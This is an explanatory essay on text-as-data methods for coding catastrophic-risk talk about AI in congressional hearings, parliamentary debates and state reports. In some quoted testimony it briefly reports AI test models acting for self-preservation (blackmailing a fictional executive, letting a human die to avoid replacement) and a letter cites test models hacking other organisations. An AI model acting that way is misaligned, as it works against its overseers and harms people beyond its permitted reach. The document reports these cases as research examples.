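# Text-as-data methods for detecting AI risk frames in legislative hearings and bills

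## Hearings, debates and bills as data

Text-as-data methods treat documents as data to be measured systematically, usually with a computer. Political scientists apply them to speeches, party programmes and laws. More recently, a smaller group of researchers has applied them to statements by legislators and committee witnesses about the dangers of artificial intelligence, trying to distinguish talk of catastrophe from talk of jobs, privacy or deepfakes. They use transcripts of committee hearings, records of debates in the chamber, committee reports and bills, which are mostly public and free.

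Counting the word "AI" is the simplest measurement, but it does not show how a speaker frames AI. On 25 June 2025 the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party heard three witnesses on AI (transcript published as *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, said "AI" eight times in his opening remarks, each time as part of an argument about rivalry between two states. Mark Beall, of the AI Policy Network, spoke next and warned of very advanced systems "that human beings may lose control of". A word count would put both speeches in the same category.

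### Frames, passages and denominators

The two speeches differ in their frame, a way of presenting an issue that stresses some aspects of it. The usual definition comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman. His *Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm* (1993) describes framing as selecting parts of a perceived reality and making them prominent, so that the text favours a certain view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it or what to do about it. Beall's testimony includes at least three of these. In it, the problem is a loss of human control, the cause is a race toward superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and the remedy is a classified government programme to test for the danger, possibly joined by a narrow dialogue with Beijing.

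An AI risk frame presents AI as a source of harm of any kind or size. At the same hearing, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi showed a poster of a therapy chatbot that had encouraged a teenager who wanted to "get rid of" his parents. This is an AI risk frame but not a catastrophic-risk frame, which is limited to mass death, lasting loss of human control or damage on a similar scale. A few minutes later, he played a clip from *The Matrix* and described humanity fighting a "rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". Because one speech can contain both frames, researchers usually code something smaller than a speech. The unit they code, called a passage here, can be a sentence, a paragraph or one speaker's turn.

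Researchers turn counts of coded passages into rates by dividing them by a total, and the choice of denominator can reverse a finding. Suppose a parliament produces 100,000 speeches a year. In one year, 200 of them are about AI, and 10 of those raise catastrophe. Two years later, 1,000 are about AI, and 30 of those raise catastrophe. Speeches raising catastrophe have tripled as a share of all speeches, from 0.01% to 0.03%, but fallen as a share of AI speeches, from 5% to 3%. The first share measures how much of the parliament's attention the danger gets, and the second measures how prominent it is in speeches about AI.

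### Measuring whether the codes are right

Any method of detecting a frame makes mistakes. Precision, recall and F1 measure how well a method avoids them. Suppose human coders find the catastrophic-risk frame in 50 of 1,000 passages, and a program flags 60 passages, 40 of them correctly. Precision, the share of flagged passages that carry the frame, is 40/60, or 67%. Recall, the share of passages carrying the frame that the program flags, is 40/50, or 80%. Flagging fewer passages tends to raise precision and lower recall, and flagging more tends to do the reverse. F1 combines the two as twice their product divided by their sum, which is 0.73 in this example.

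Accuracy is a poor measure of a program's performance when the frame is rare. The program above codes 970 of the 1,000 passages correctly, an accuracy of 97%, but a program that never flags anything would still score 95%.

Cohen's kappa similarly measures agreement between two coders, corrected for chance. Suppose two people read the same 100 passages and each find the frame in 10. They agree on 6 of the positives and on 86 of the negatives, so they agree on 92% of passages. But two people who each said "yes" at random a tenth of the time would agree on 82% (0.1 × 0.1 plus 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.56. Zero means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. How well real coders agree on AI risk has to be tested separately.

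### What Congress publishes

The official transcript is the fullest source for a US hearing. Committees send transcripts to the Government Publishing Office, which publishes them on its free website, GovInfo, as PDF and plain text. The collection runs from the 104th Congress (1995–96) onward, and the office is still adding older hearings. The plain-text files omit graphics, including scanned pages, so a letter that a witness submitted on paper may appear only in the PDF.

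A printed hearing contains much more than speech. The Congressional Research Service's *Publications of Congressional Committees* (2014) lists the testimony, the members' questions and the answers, prepared statements by members, witnesses and other interested parties, and supporting documents. It also describes the testimony as "edited transcripts". Speakers do some of that editing themselves. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Frequent Questions about Congressional Transcripts and Testimony Statements*, agency officials see the transcript and edit it before it is printed. An agency witness's printed words are therefore not strictly the words spoken in the room, though nobody seems to have measured how much such edits change.

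Publication delay is a bigger problem. GovInfo's *Congressional Hearings* says that hearings are normally published two months to two years after they are held, and that not every hearing appears because committees decide whether to publish. ProQuest's *Committee Hearings*, a guide from a commercial database, gives six months to a year as typical and notes that some hearings are never published. The delay matters a lot for a subject that changes as fast as AI. A researcher who downloads the collection today and plots catastrophe talk by year will see a drop in the last year or two because committees have not yet released the transcripts. Dividing by the number of hearings published so far helps only if committees that publish slowly talk about AI in the same way as those that publish quickly.

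Some hearing transcripts never become available. Hiray, Liu and colleagues (2024) could get no transcripts from the House Energy and Commerce Committee for 2021 and 2022 when they built *CoCoHD*, a large hearing dataset. They say that video records took priority over text during the pandemic. The committee oversees technology companies, so the missing years are not a random sample of congressional talk.

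Other kinds of document fill parts of the gap, each with its own bias. Written testimony often appears on a committee's website within days. It suits a study of what witnesses think, but it omits the questioning, when most members make any remarks they have about AI.

The Congressional Record covers the floor of both chambers. McGill University's library guide *Congressional Record* describes it as substantially verbatim, but says that members may add remarks they never spoke and, with unanimous consent, retract or rewrite what they did say. Few other countries allow this. Since 1978, unspoken remarks should have been marked with a bullet or a different typeface, but the guide warns that the marking is unreliable. A count of speeches in the Record therefore includes some that were never delivered.

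Committee reports explain a bill, argue for it and may include the minority's dissent. They are useful evidence of how a committee chose to describe a danger, but they are written collectively, so they don't fit a dataset that assigns each text to a speaker. Bills are even harder to fit because they have sponsors but no speakers, and the same wording recurs across versions.

Two teams have collected transcripts of US congressional hearings in bulk. Hiray and colleagues gathered 32,435, dating from January 1997 to January 2024. Their paper gives the average length as 33,274 words in one place and 38,724 in another. The larger figure fits their count of 1,810 sentences per hearing at about 21 words each. Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar (2025), in *C-QUERI*, split 16,130 hearings into 3,319,386 speaking turns, but they took their transcripts from GovInfo in April 2022, before ChatGPT came out that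 November. Anyone studying what Congress has said about AI since then has to use these teams' methods and gather the recent transcripts themselves.

### Debates in other parliaments

Most parliaments publish an official report of debates, and many that follow the British model call it Hansard. According to the UK Parliament's *About Hansard (the Official Report)*, a member's words go online within about three hours and the full daily edition follows the next morning, so the delay that distorts American hearing data hardly arises. The text is "substantially verbatim", with repetitions and obvious mistakes removed by reporters. This makes it unsuitable for some measurements of frames, such as a study of hesitation, but does not harm most. Most of the pre-2010 text comes from scanned volumes and contains scanning errors.

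Words are sometimes deleted outright from Hansard. *Unfit for Hansard?* (Feldman, 2025) collects cases ranging from wartime censorship to an expletive that the Speaker removed in 2008. In a 1966 case, the Chancellor of the Exchequer struck out a possible slur on farmers, and the Speaker had it restored. Feldman describes pure expungements as rare, and they seem unlikely to distort a count of speeches about AI.

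Analysts can more easily overlook that evidence to British select committees, though transcribed by Hansard staff, is published on each committee's own page and not among the debates. These committees, where outside experts answer questions, are the closest British equivalent to American hearings. A study that downloads "Hansard" to compare with congressional hearings is therefore comparing politicians debating each other with politicians questioning witnesses. Editing can also differ between committees and debates. Under the Parliament of Australia's *Hansard Mission Statement*, reporters keep committee witnesses' words largely verbatim but edit speeches in the chambers more freely.

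The main resource for comparisons across countries is ParlaMint, a family of corpora (bodies of text prepared for analysis) in a common format. *ParlaMint II* (Erjavec, Kopp and colleagues, 2024) describes corpora from 29 national and regional parliaments, with 8 million speeches, 1.2 billion words, and the speakers' names, parties and often birth dates. A machine translation into English lets researchers run one English word list over all 29, but the results then reflect the translator's vocabulary as well as the members'. Only the Belgian corpus includes committees. The July 2025 release, *ParlaMint 5.0* (2025), still covers mostly 2015 to mid-2022, as does a convenient version in table form with topic labels, announced in CLARIN.SI's *Parliamentary ParlaCAP Dataset and CAP Topic Classifier*. ParlaMint is therefore an excellent baseline for how Europeans talked about AI before ChatGPT,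 but it contains almost none of the talk of catastrophe that came after.

National projects cover more recent debates. *GermaParl v2.3.0-rc1* (Leonhardt and Blaette, 2025) covers the German Bundestag up to March 2025, and a separate corpus contains speeches from 33 parliaments. Sketch Engine's *ParlaTalk* is a set of automatically updated debate corpora that had reached 2.8 billion words by June 2025, though some of the chambers it covers release their records in batches, up to a year late.

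### From a PDF to a table

Researchers usually aim to convert a transcript into a table with one row per speaker turn and columns for date, committee, speaker, role and text. This takes several steps, each of which can introduce errors. The June 2025 hearing illustrates most of these problems.

That transcript is on Congress.gov in the form the court-reporting firm produced, with a number at the end of every printed line and a job code at the top of every page. Both have to be removed before the text is analyzed. Beall told the committee that smugglers had taken about $2 billion worth of advanced chips into China. In the file, "$2" falls at the end of line 347 and "billion" starts the next, so joining the lines without removing the line number yields "$2 347 billion". Deleting every number at the end of a line would lose real figures. A safer rule deletes a number only if it is one higher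 than the last number deleted. The page code also interrupts Beall's sentence about a hostile nation developing superintelligence, and a program that treats the page break as the end of a paragraph cuts the sentence in two.

The next step is to identify who is speaking. Each turn opens with a label such as "Mr. Beall.", and a search for that pattern finds most turns, but Rudra and colleagues found that committees and years differ in how they use titles, full names and capitals. For example, the chairman introduces "Dr. Mahnken", but the label reads "Mr. Mahnken". So they combined hand-written search patterns with BERT, an early language model, to pick out names. They checked 5,000 of the resulting turns by hand and found that about 94% were right. Of the 302 errors, 226 merged two or more turns and 76 split a single turn.

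For a study of trends, the difference between Congresses matters more than that average. In the 112th Congress (2011–12), only 4 of the 500 turns checked were wrong. In the 117th (2021–22), 77 of 500 (15%) were wrong, and 69 of those were turns run together. When a witness's warning is merged with the question before it, the witness's words appear in the table under a member of Congress. If that happens more often in recent years, members will seem to have grown more worried about AI even if only the witnesses have.

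The opposite error, splitting one speech into several, is easy to make at this hearing. Krishnamoorthi's opening statement stops six times for a poster or a video, and the transcript repeats his name after each stop. A program that starts a new turn at each speaker label will therefore divide the speech into seven turns. Two of the seven concern AI beyond human control or the builders' own fear of it, so the speech contributes two positive rows out of seven if the turns are left separate, or one out of one if they are merged. The transcript also marks the clip from *The Matrix* only as "[Video shown.]", and the reader learns what was in it only because Krishnamoorthi described it.

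Researchers then have to distinguish members from witnesses, since a warning from a legislator and a warning from an invited expert are evidence of different things. GovInfo supplies lists of members and witnesses with each hearing, though the lists are sometimes incomplete. Rudra and colleagues matched names against those lists and a database of members of Congress. They also trained a classifier to separate questions from answers and report that it was right 87% of the time. One figure behind that result, 291 out of 379 (77%), shows why the definitions above need care. The paper's text describes the 379 as all the true questions, which makes 77% the recall, but the caption to its table describes them as all the turns that the program called questions, which makes 77% the precision.

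The next step is to remove procedural turns, such as "you may proceed", thanks and points of order. In most of the ParlaMint corpora, the chair gives about half the speeches, and nearly all of those are procedural. Leaving them in would distort comparisons between countries, because the chair's share of speeches varies. Someone other than the chair gives 46% of speeches in the Austrian corpus and 98% in the British one. If 1% of substantive speeches in each country raised catastrophe, the share of all speeches would be 0.46% in Austria and 0.98% in Britain, and the British would look twice as alarmed. Dropping everything the chair says is reasonable for a European plenary, but it would be a mistake for an American hearing, where the chair usually opens with a substantive speech.

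With the pieces merged, the start of the June 2025 hearing looks like this:

| Turn | Speaker | Role | Keep? | Matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moolenaar | Member (chair) | Yes | AI as a new Cold War with China |
| 2 | Krishnamoorthi | Member | Yes | Chatbots, an armed robot dog, *The Matrix*, a bill on AI safety |
| 3 | Moolenaar | Member (chair) | No | Statements for the record; introduces witnesses |
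| 4 | Mahnken | Witness | Yes | Long competition with China |
| 5 | Moolenaar | Member (chair) | No | Gives Beall the floor |
| 6 | Beall | Witness | Yes | Chip smuggling, superintelligence, loss of control |

AI slipping out of human control comes up in turns 2 and 6, which make up a third of all the turns and half of the substantive ones.

The last step is to divide speaking turns into passages. Whole turns are too coarse for opening statements, as Krishnamoorthi's shows, and single sentences are often too fine. For example, a coder who saw only Beall's sentence "This is humanity against time" could not know that it was about AI. Paragraphs are a common compromise, although the stenographer decides where they break in a transcript.

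Researchers also need to check for duplicates. *How can I find transcripts on hearings*, a guide for users of government documents, notes that the written statement usually follows directly after the witness has read all or part of it aloud, so the same warning can enter the table twice. Early transcripts may not have this problem. The June 2025 file has only a bracketed note where Mahnken's written statement would go, and then the chairman calls the next witness. A researcher who mixes such files with finished prints will get higher frame counts from the finished prints because they include the written statements.

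### Talk that no hearing corpus holds

A corpus of published hearings leaves out discussions that committees hold in other formats. On 16 April 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee discussed "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" with company executives and academics. Representative Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us," and then called for serious federal money for AI safety research. This is a very clear case of catastrophic risk being raised and answered, but the event was a roundtable, so the corpus would not include it. The quotations come from a news report that appears on a congressional website as *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Rep. Dave Min's office, 2026)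 and also ran in Newsday. Because a journalist selected them, they can show that the subject came up but not what share of the session it took.

Letters also fall outside a corpus of hearings, debates and bills. On 10 August 2026 Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), 19 House members in all, wrote to the Speaker to ask for open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. They cited incidents in which test models from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked other organisations, and wanted Congress to act before such an incident led to "a much larger catastrophe". The letter's next paragraph is about unemployment. Because the letter is dated, signed and explicit, it is better evidence of what those 19 members were prepared to put their names to than most five-minute rounds of questions. A hearing corpus would include their concern only if the Speaker granted the request or they raised it at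 another hearing.

The same happens abroad. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), a running list that covered 68 countries by May 2026, includes expert round tables in Argentina's Chamber of Deputies, a seminar on AI and cybercrime in Algeria and a cross-party caucus on emerging technology in Canada. Few of these would appear in a plenary record. My guess, which the April roundtable fits, is that legislators prefer informal settings for speculative or frightening subjects. If so, hearing data will understate how often they discuss catastrophe. Formal settings might equally encourage dramatic statements for the cameras.

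### Motions that a chatbot helped to write

A newer concern is that some of the record may have been written by large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots). Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, looked for such writing in Swedish parliamentary motions, which are written proposals from members, and in written statements to the UK Parliament. For each country they took 1,400 texts from 2014 to 2020, before chatbots were in general use. They used one prompt to have a model summarise each text and another to have a model write a full text from the summary. They then trained a detector to distinguish the original texts from the generated ones.

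The detector is simple enough to inspect. It gives a weight to every word and every pair of neighbouring words, adds up the weights in a text, and classifies the text as machine-written if the total is zero or more. A word that occurs 30 times in the machine texts and 10 times in the human ones starts with a weight of (30 − 10) / (30 + 10), or 0.5, and training then adjusts it. On paragraphs held back for testing, the detector's F1 score was 0.94 for English and 0.97 for Swedish.

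The detector flagged 0.03% of Swedish motions as whole texts in the 2021–22 session and 6.5% in 2025–26. The share of motions with at least one flagged paragraph rose from 1% to 9.4%. For British statements, the share flagged as whole texts rose from 0.13% in 2021 to 2.1% in the first four months of 2026, and the share with at least one flagged paragraph rose from 2.4% to 15.5%. The 2021 figures are false alarms, more or less by definition, so the British paragraph figure for 2026 is probably a couple of points too high, but the rise is far larger than that. None of the texts disclosed the use of AI.

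In its press release *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions*, Chalmers University of Technology, the lead author's university, puts the Swedish total at around 300 motions in the last session and refers to "all motions". But Suvanto and colleagues removed texts under 2,000 characters, which cut the Swedish files from 28,519 to 13,565, so their percentages describe only the longer motions.

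Suvanto and colleagues measured who wrote the text and did not test for changes in what it argued or how members describe AI. Their result is still a reason to be careful with any trend in vocabulary after 2022. If members who used to write their own motions now start from a chatbot's draft, the chatbot's verbal habits could spread words such as "risks", "safeguards" or "unprecedented" through the record without any member changing their opinion. A method that counts words would then wrongly show growing alarm. The university found no significant differences between parties, which would make comparing parties within one year safer than comparing different years. A researcher can test for the effect by running the trend with and without the flagged texts.

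Hearings may also contain text written by language models. Suvanto and colleagues left transcribed speech out of their study because it is harder to imitate for training, but they note that a speaker can read out a manuscript that a model wrote. Printed hearings contain a great deal of prepared testimony, which is also written in advance.

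## Rules for coding a passage as catastrophic risk

Once a transcript is a table of passages, a researcher has to decide what counts as raising catastrophic risk from AI, and should do so before choosing a method. Someone who starts from a list of alarming words has in effect defined catastrophe as any passage that contains them, and has no independent definition to check the list against. A program that learns from labelled examples still needs a shared definition, because if the labellers have different ideas of catastrophe, the program learns a blend of them.

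The written rules for coding this frame, called a codebook, have to separate mentions from invocations. A mention is the appearance of a listed word, such as "existential", whatever the speaker means by it. An invocation is a passage in which a speaker raises catastrophic risk from AI as something to consider, whether to affirm, report or reject it. Many passages contain only one of the two.

### How large a harm counts

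*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines catastrophic risk as the risk of serious harm on a wide scale, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the world's social and political order. Existential risk is the subset that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. A pandemic that killed five million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity would recover.

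The second half of the definition, about the global order, is broad. Chin's list of six catastrophic risks includes geopolitical risk, alongside weapons, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control and environmental damage. At the June 2025 hearing of the House Select Committee on the CCP, Chairman John Moolenaar said the issue was "whether the future is shaped by freedom or digital tyranny". A coder could fairly count that as a severe disruption of the global political order. But the same reasoning would include most speeches about an AI race with China, and the count would then mainly track US-China rivalry. The narrower definition used so far (mass death, lasting loss of human control, or damage on a similar scale) excludes Moolenaar's remark. Either definition is defensible, but rates from one can't be compared with rates from the other.

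Legislators use the term more loosely than Chin does. In the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Advanced Technology* (2023), the transcript of a hearing on 19 September 2023, Senator Maggie Hassan complained that Congress had paid too little attention to "so-called catastrophic risks" from AI. Her example was "the ability of AI to help terrorists develop and use unconventional weapons". She didn't say how many people such a weapon might kill, and it could be a dozen or millions. A coder who required several million deaths would have to reject the passage, even though Hassan called the risk catastrophic. Since speakers seldom give a death toll, it seems more sensible to accept this class of weapon as large enough. Bills sometimes specify a number, because a legal definition may need a threshold.

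No standard scheme exists for coding catastrophic risk. Chin's survey of earlier work includes one scheme that sorts catastrophic risks into malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs, and another that divides existential risk into decisive and accumulative kinds. Chin calls the choice of categories in this literature "fairly subjective". A team therefore has to publish its coding rules with its results.

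### Five separate decisions

Two coders can't see why they disagree from a single yes-or-no judgement, but they can easily find the disagreement if they separately record the source of the harm, its size, how it would occur, the speaker and the speaker's stance.

Speakers at AI hearings sometimes warn of mass death without blaming AI. At the September 2023 Senate hearing, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said that terrorists might create pathogens both highly contagious and highly lethal. In that part of his testimony, he attributed the danger to gene editing, which had become cheap enough for amateurs. The next witness, Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, described much the same disaster but attributed it to AI. He said that without safeguards, AI would keep lowering the barriers until "a lone actor can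 cause a pandemic killing millions".

The size of a harm is harder to judge. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2024), the record of a copyright hearing on 12 July 2023, the artist Karla Ortiz cited an estimate that generative AI would "diminish or outright destroy" about 300 million jobs. The number is enormous, but the harm is lost work, so the passage carries an AI risk frame but not a catastrophic one. It would be catastrophic if she had added that mass unemployment would bring societies down. Chin uses that chain of events to explain second-order risks, which follow from an earlier harm. The coder should count a second-order risk only if the speaker mentions it.

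A debate in the UK House of Lords is harder to code. In Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate*, a copy of the official record, a peer argues that AI developers should have to disclose and pay for the content they use. Otherwise, the peer says, the threat to free media, and so to democracy, is "genuinely existential". The peer concedes that people use the term too much but insists that this case is real, so it is not a figure of speech. But Chin's definition requires disruption of the *global* order, and harm to one country's democracy doesn't meet it. I would exclude the passage, though a team studying threats to democracy might include it.

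A passage can count as catastrophic risk if the speaker identifies humanity as the victim, even without describing the harm. Senator Mitt Romney told the September hearing that AI brought "enormous risks to humanity at large", in a list that also included national security and jobs. This qualifies, although he gave no scenario. Senator Thom Tillis, at the copyright hearing, worried that some in Congress thought AI was "a threat to the future" and added that he was "not in that camp". This doesn't qualify, even as a dismissal of catastrophic risk, because the passage doesn't make clear whose future he meant or what would happen to it.

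The route is how the harm would come about, and four categories cover most testimony. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses AI to do harm. An accident means that a system fails but people can still stop it. Loss of control means that a system acts against people's wishes and they can't stop it. War covers states that use AI against each other and AI systems that escalate a crisis into fighting. Coders also need a "not stated" option for remarks that give no route, such as Romney's.

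Coders should choose the route by what happens in the passage, because speakers' own labels are a poor guide. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the June 2025 hearing that people could misuse AI and that AI systems could also do things their creators did not intend, which he called "accident risks". Chin makes a similar split between misuse and accident. Clark's example of an accident risk was an experiment in which Claude, Anthropic's model, tried to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. Under the four routes, that is much closer to loss of control, because the system was working against the people in charge of it.

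I doubt finer distinctions would help. Chin places each risk on seven dimensions, including whether it involves one agent or several and whether the harm reaches people outside the activity that caused it. Chin rates the reach of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk as "internalized", meaning that the consequences fall mostly on those directly involved. That is hard to reconcile with a released pathogen. If the dimensions are this hard to apply to a full scenario, they will be even harder to apply to one paragraph of testimony.

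Recording the speaker can be difficult because witnesses often respond by agreeing with the questioner's words. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi described to Clark an Anthropic experiment in which an AI named Alex could let a man named Kyle die. He said Alex chose to save itself and "essentially, kill the human". Clark first said that Anthropic tests its models in extreme circumstances, and when pressed he answered, "Correct." That answer has no content by itself, so the coder has to carry the content over from the question and record the agreement as Clark's. The exchange still doesn't meet the size criterion because it concerns one fictional person in a test, though a coder who had just read Krishnamoorthi's opening remarks about *The Matrix* might be tempted to count it.

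### What the speaker does with the risk

Coders record the speaker's stance as asserting the risk, reporting that others assert it, asking about it or dismissing it. Conditional warnings such as Alstott's count as assertions, since almost every warning depends on somebody failing to act.

Speakers often report a warning and then endorse it within a few lines. Mark Beall told the June 2025 hearing that Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners were warning of catastrophe, then added that "we might be wise to start to pay a little bit of attention". A coder who sees only the first part would record a report, but the whole passage is an assertion because Beall endorses the warning.

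Questions need a similar rule. At the April 2026 roundtable, Representative Eli Crane asked whether the danger of humanity's destruction was real. Romney asked how to keep the world's worst actors away from a technology they could use to "threaten humanity". Romney's question assumes the danger is real, so it should be coded with the assertions.

Dismissals are easy to misread. For example, law professor Matthew Sag told the copyright hearing that "we are still a long way from the science fiction version" of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks). He said that version "refuses to open the pod bay doors", a reference to the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Sag was denying that such a machine was near, but he did not say it could never be built.

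Two months later, William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, described uncontrollable, autonomous AI as science fiction, according to a hearing summary by the lobbying firm Tiber Creek Group (2023). When Senator Richard Blumenthal asked how to stop those fears from coming true, Dally said he meant uncontrollable general intelligence, not autonomous systems more broadly. The codebook should therefore ask coders to note exactly what a speaker dismisses.

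Blumenthal had used the phrase himself in July 2023 to the opposite effect. In the U.S. Senate transcript, he says "the science fiction image of an intelligence device out of control" rivets people's attention. But he then tells the witnesses that their "objective, fact-based views" reinforce the nightmares, mentions human extinction, and says the fears need to be addressed. A coder who stopped reading at "science fiction" would record an assertion of catastrophic risk as a dismissal.

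A speaker's stance on the risk is also separate from the policies the speaker supports. Robert Atkinson, who dismissed the danger at the same roundtable as Crane, still supported safety research. "We need to know a lot more about how the models work," he said in the news report posted by Rep. Min's office. Coders who inferred his stance from that support would group him with the people he disagreed with.

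These decisions fit into a short codebook entry:

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Definition | The speaker raises the possibility that AI will cause mass death, lasting loss of human control or damage on a similar scale. |
| Include | Deaths in the millions; humanity as the victim; AI that permanently escapes human control; AI that helps someone make or use biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons; the speaker's own label "catastrophic" or "existential", unless the passage points to a smaller harm. |
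| Exclude | Threats to a firm, an industry or one country's institutions; harm to individuals; job losses, unless the speaker goes on to social collapse; rivalry with another state by itself; disasters with a cause other than AI. |
| Fiction | Count a machine from a film or novel that escapes control if the speaker uses it to stand for real AI, even to mock the comparison. |
| Context | Read the whole speaking turn, then code the passage. |
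| Record | Source, size, route, speaker and stance, each in its own column. |

### Six test passages

Six short passages show how the entry works. Four of them, from Alstott, Hassan, Sag and Krishnamoorthi, have already come up.

The fifth passage is from *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's transcript of a hearing on 22 June 2023. Representative Zoe Lofgren listed misinformation, discrimination, cybersecurity, and longer-term economic and national security risks, then said that "some have even posited existential risks to the very nature of our society".

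The last is from Danielle Coffey, who heads a trade association for news publishers. She said at a Senate hearing on 10 January 2024 that AI summaries of articles would become "an existential threat to our industry", according to the technology news site The Decoder.

| Passage | Words | Size | Route | Stance | Invocation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alstott, witness | "a lone actor can cause a pandemic killing millions" | Millions of deaths | Misuse | Asserts | Yes |
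| Hassan, member | "help terrorists develop and use unconventional weapons" | Class of weapon | Misuse | Asserts | Yes |
| Lofgren, member | "some have even posited existential risks" | Speaker's label | Not stated | Reports | Yes |
| Sag, witness | "a long way from the science fiction version" | Fictional machine out of control | Loss of control | Dismisses | Yes, narrowly |
| Coffey, witness | "an existential threat to our industry" | One industry | Does not apply | Does not apply | No |
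| Krishnamoorthi, member | "the last of humankind fighting a rogue AI army" | Humanity | Loss of control | Asserts | Yes |

AI is the source of the harm in all six passages, so only the other columns distinguish them. Matching totals are weak evidence that two measures capture the same thing. A count of passages that contain "existential" or "catastrophic" and a count of passages that assert a catastrophic risk both give three out of six, but only Hassan's passage is in both. The first count also includes Lofgren's and Coffey's passages, and the second includes Alstott's and Krishnamoorthi's.

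Lofgren's remark is the hardest to code, and two careful coders could easily disagree about it. "The very nature of our society" sounds rather like the peer's threat to democracy, which the entry excludes. I would still count it, because her list rises in severity from near-term risks to national security to existential risk. She was also passing on other people's warnings, and the "existential risk" that prominent figures were discussing in mid-2023 usually meant human extinction.

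The transcript also prints her statement twice, once as spoken and once as prepared. The spoken version mentions existential risks in the same sentence as economic and national security risks, while the prepared version puts them in a separate sentence. Someone coding sentence by sentence would therefore find a mixed passage in the spoken version and a purely existential one in the prepared version, and a search for exact duplicates would miss the repetition.

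Coffey's testimony has the reverse problem, because the phrase with "existential" occurs only in the spoken version. In the written version, *Statement of Danielle Coffey*, Coffey (2024) described local news outlets as "fighting for their lives". A corpus of written testimony would therefore produce no false alarm for "existential" here, although a keyword list that included "lives" might pick up the other metaphor.

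Sag's passage counts only because of the rule on fiction. The machine he describes disobeys, but he never says that anyone dies. A stricter team could drop that rule and lose very little, as long as it applied the change to every passage. Krishnamoorthi's passage on *The Matrix* would still count without the rule, because he went on to call the film a "nightmare scenario" that should wake Congress up. He also said that China was pushing to dominate artificial general intelligence, "which will inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us". "Which" could refer to the technology or to China. If it means China, that sentence is about misuse by a state, and only the description of the film is about loss of control.

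### How one team coded 18 state reports

Similar questions arose in *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), which compared the risks in reports by US state AI committees with the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 700 risks drawn from 65 documents. The paper counted 31 states that had set up committees to study AI, 18 of which had published reports, dated from 2020 to 2025. The repository sorts its risks into 24 subdomains within seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations.

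The coding rule required an explicit statement of a risk, challenge or concern, however brief. "There is a risk that individual data is leaked" counted, but "data privacy is important" did not. One researcher then matched each statement to one or more subdomains, consulting colleagues as needed. For example, a sentence about biased training data that leads to unequal outcomes was coded as both unfair discrimination and unequal performance across groups.

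| Subdomain | State reports | Repository documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal performance across groups | 50% | 17% |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 50% | 33% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 50% | 51% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 11% | 25% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 5% | 33% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 0% | 48% |

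The paper's text gives 13% for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, but its table gives 16%. Two of the 18 reports would be 11% and three would be nearly 17%, so only the table's figure can be right.

Even those three reports may not discuss catastrophic risk. The subdomain covers both cyberattacks and weapons that could kill millions, so a report from a committee concerned only about hackers in the state's computers would be coded there too. At most three reports, then, could have raised catastrophic misuse under that heading. The zero in the last row is easier to interpret, because a report that never mentions AI with goals of its own can't warn that such an AI will take over.

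The comparison with the repository is less fair than it looks from the percentages, because the repository's documents were chosen for classifying AI risks, whereas several of the committees were mainly asking how to use AI in government or attract business. Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge this difference. They also used a loose cut-off for calling a subdomain over- or under-represented. It was a standardised residual (a measure of how far a count lies from what chance would predict) of 1.28 in either direction, which they describe as 90% confidence. For a normal distribution, chance alone would produce a residual beyond that cut-off about one time in five. The gap between 0% and 48% is far too big to result from a loose cut-off, but smaller gaps deserve more caution.

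The rule also does not account for stance. Among the six test passages, it would probably count Lofgren's report and Alstott's warning equally, count Coffey's passage under economic harm, and exclude Sag's because he expresses no concern. Omitting stance matters less for committee reports, which present a group's view, than for a hearing where witnesses argue with each other.

In another part of the study, Migineishvili and colleagues did measure emphasis. They scored each state's treatment of benefits and risks in nine areas as zero if absent, one if mentioned in passing and two if substantive. For government services, the 18 states scored a combined 30 out of a possible 36 on benefits and 21 on risks. The same scale would suit hearings, where Lofgren's half-sentence would score one and Alstott's testimony on biological attacks would score two.

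### Rival pictures or overlapping labels

The repository allows a passage to carry several labels at once. Some scholars think this overlooks how talk of extinction competes with talk of present harms. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes three "imaginaries", or shared visions of the future that shape which policies seem possible, and examines one text for each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen calls for faster technological growth in his manifesto and treats regulation as an obstacle. The Distributed AI Research Institute focuses on the communities that existing technology harms and defends their right to refuse it.

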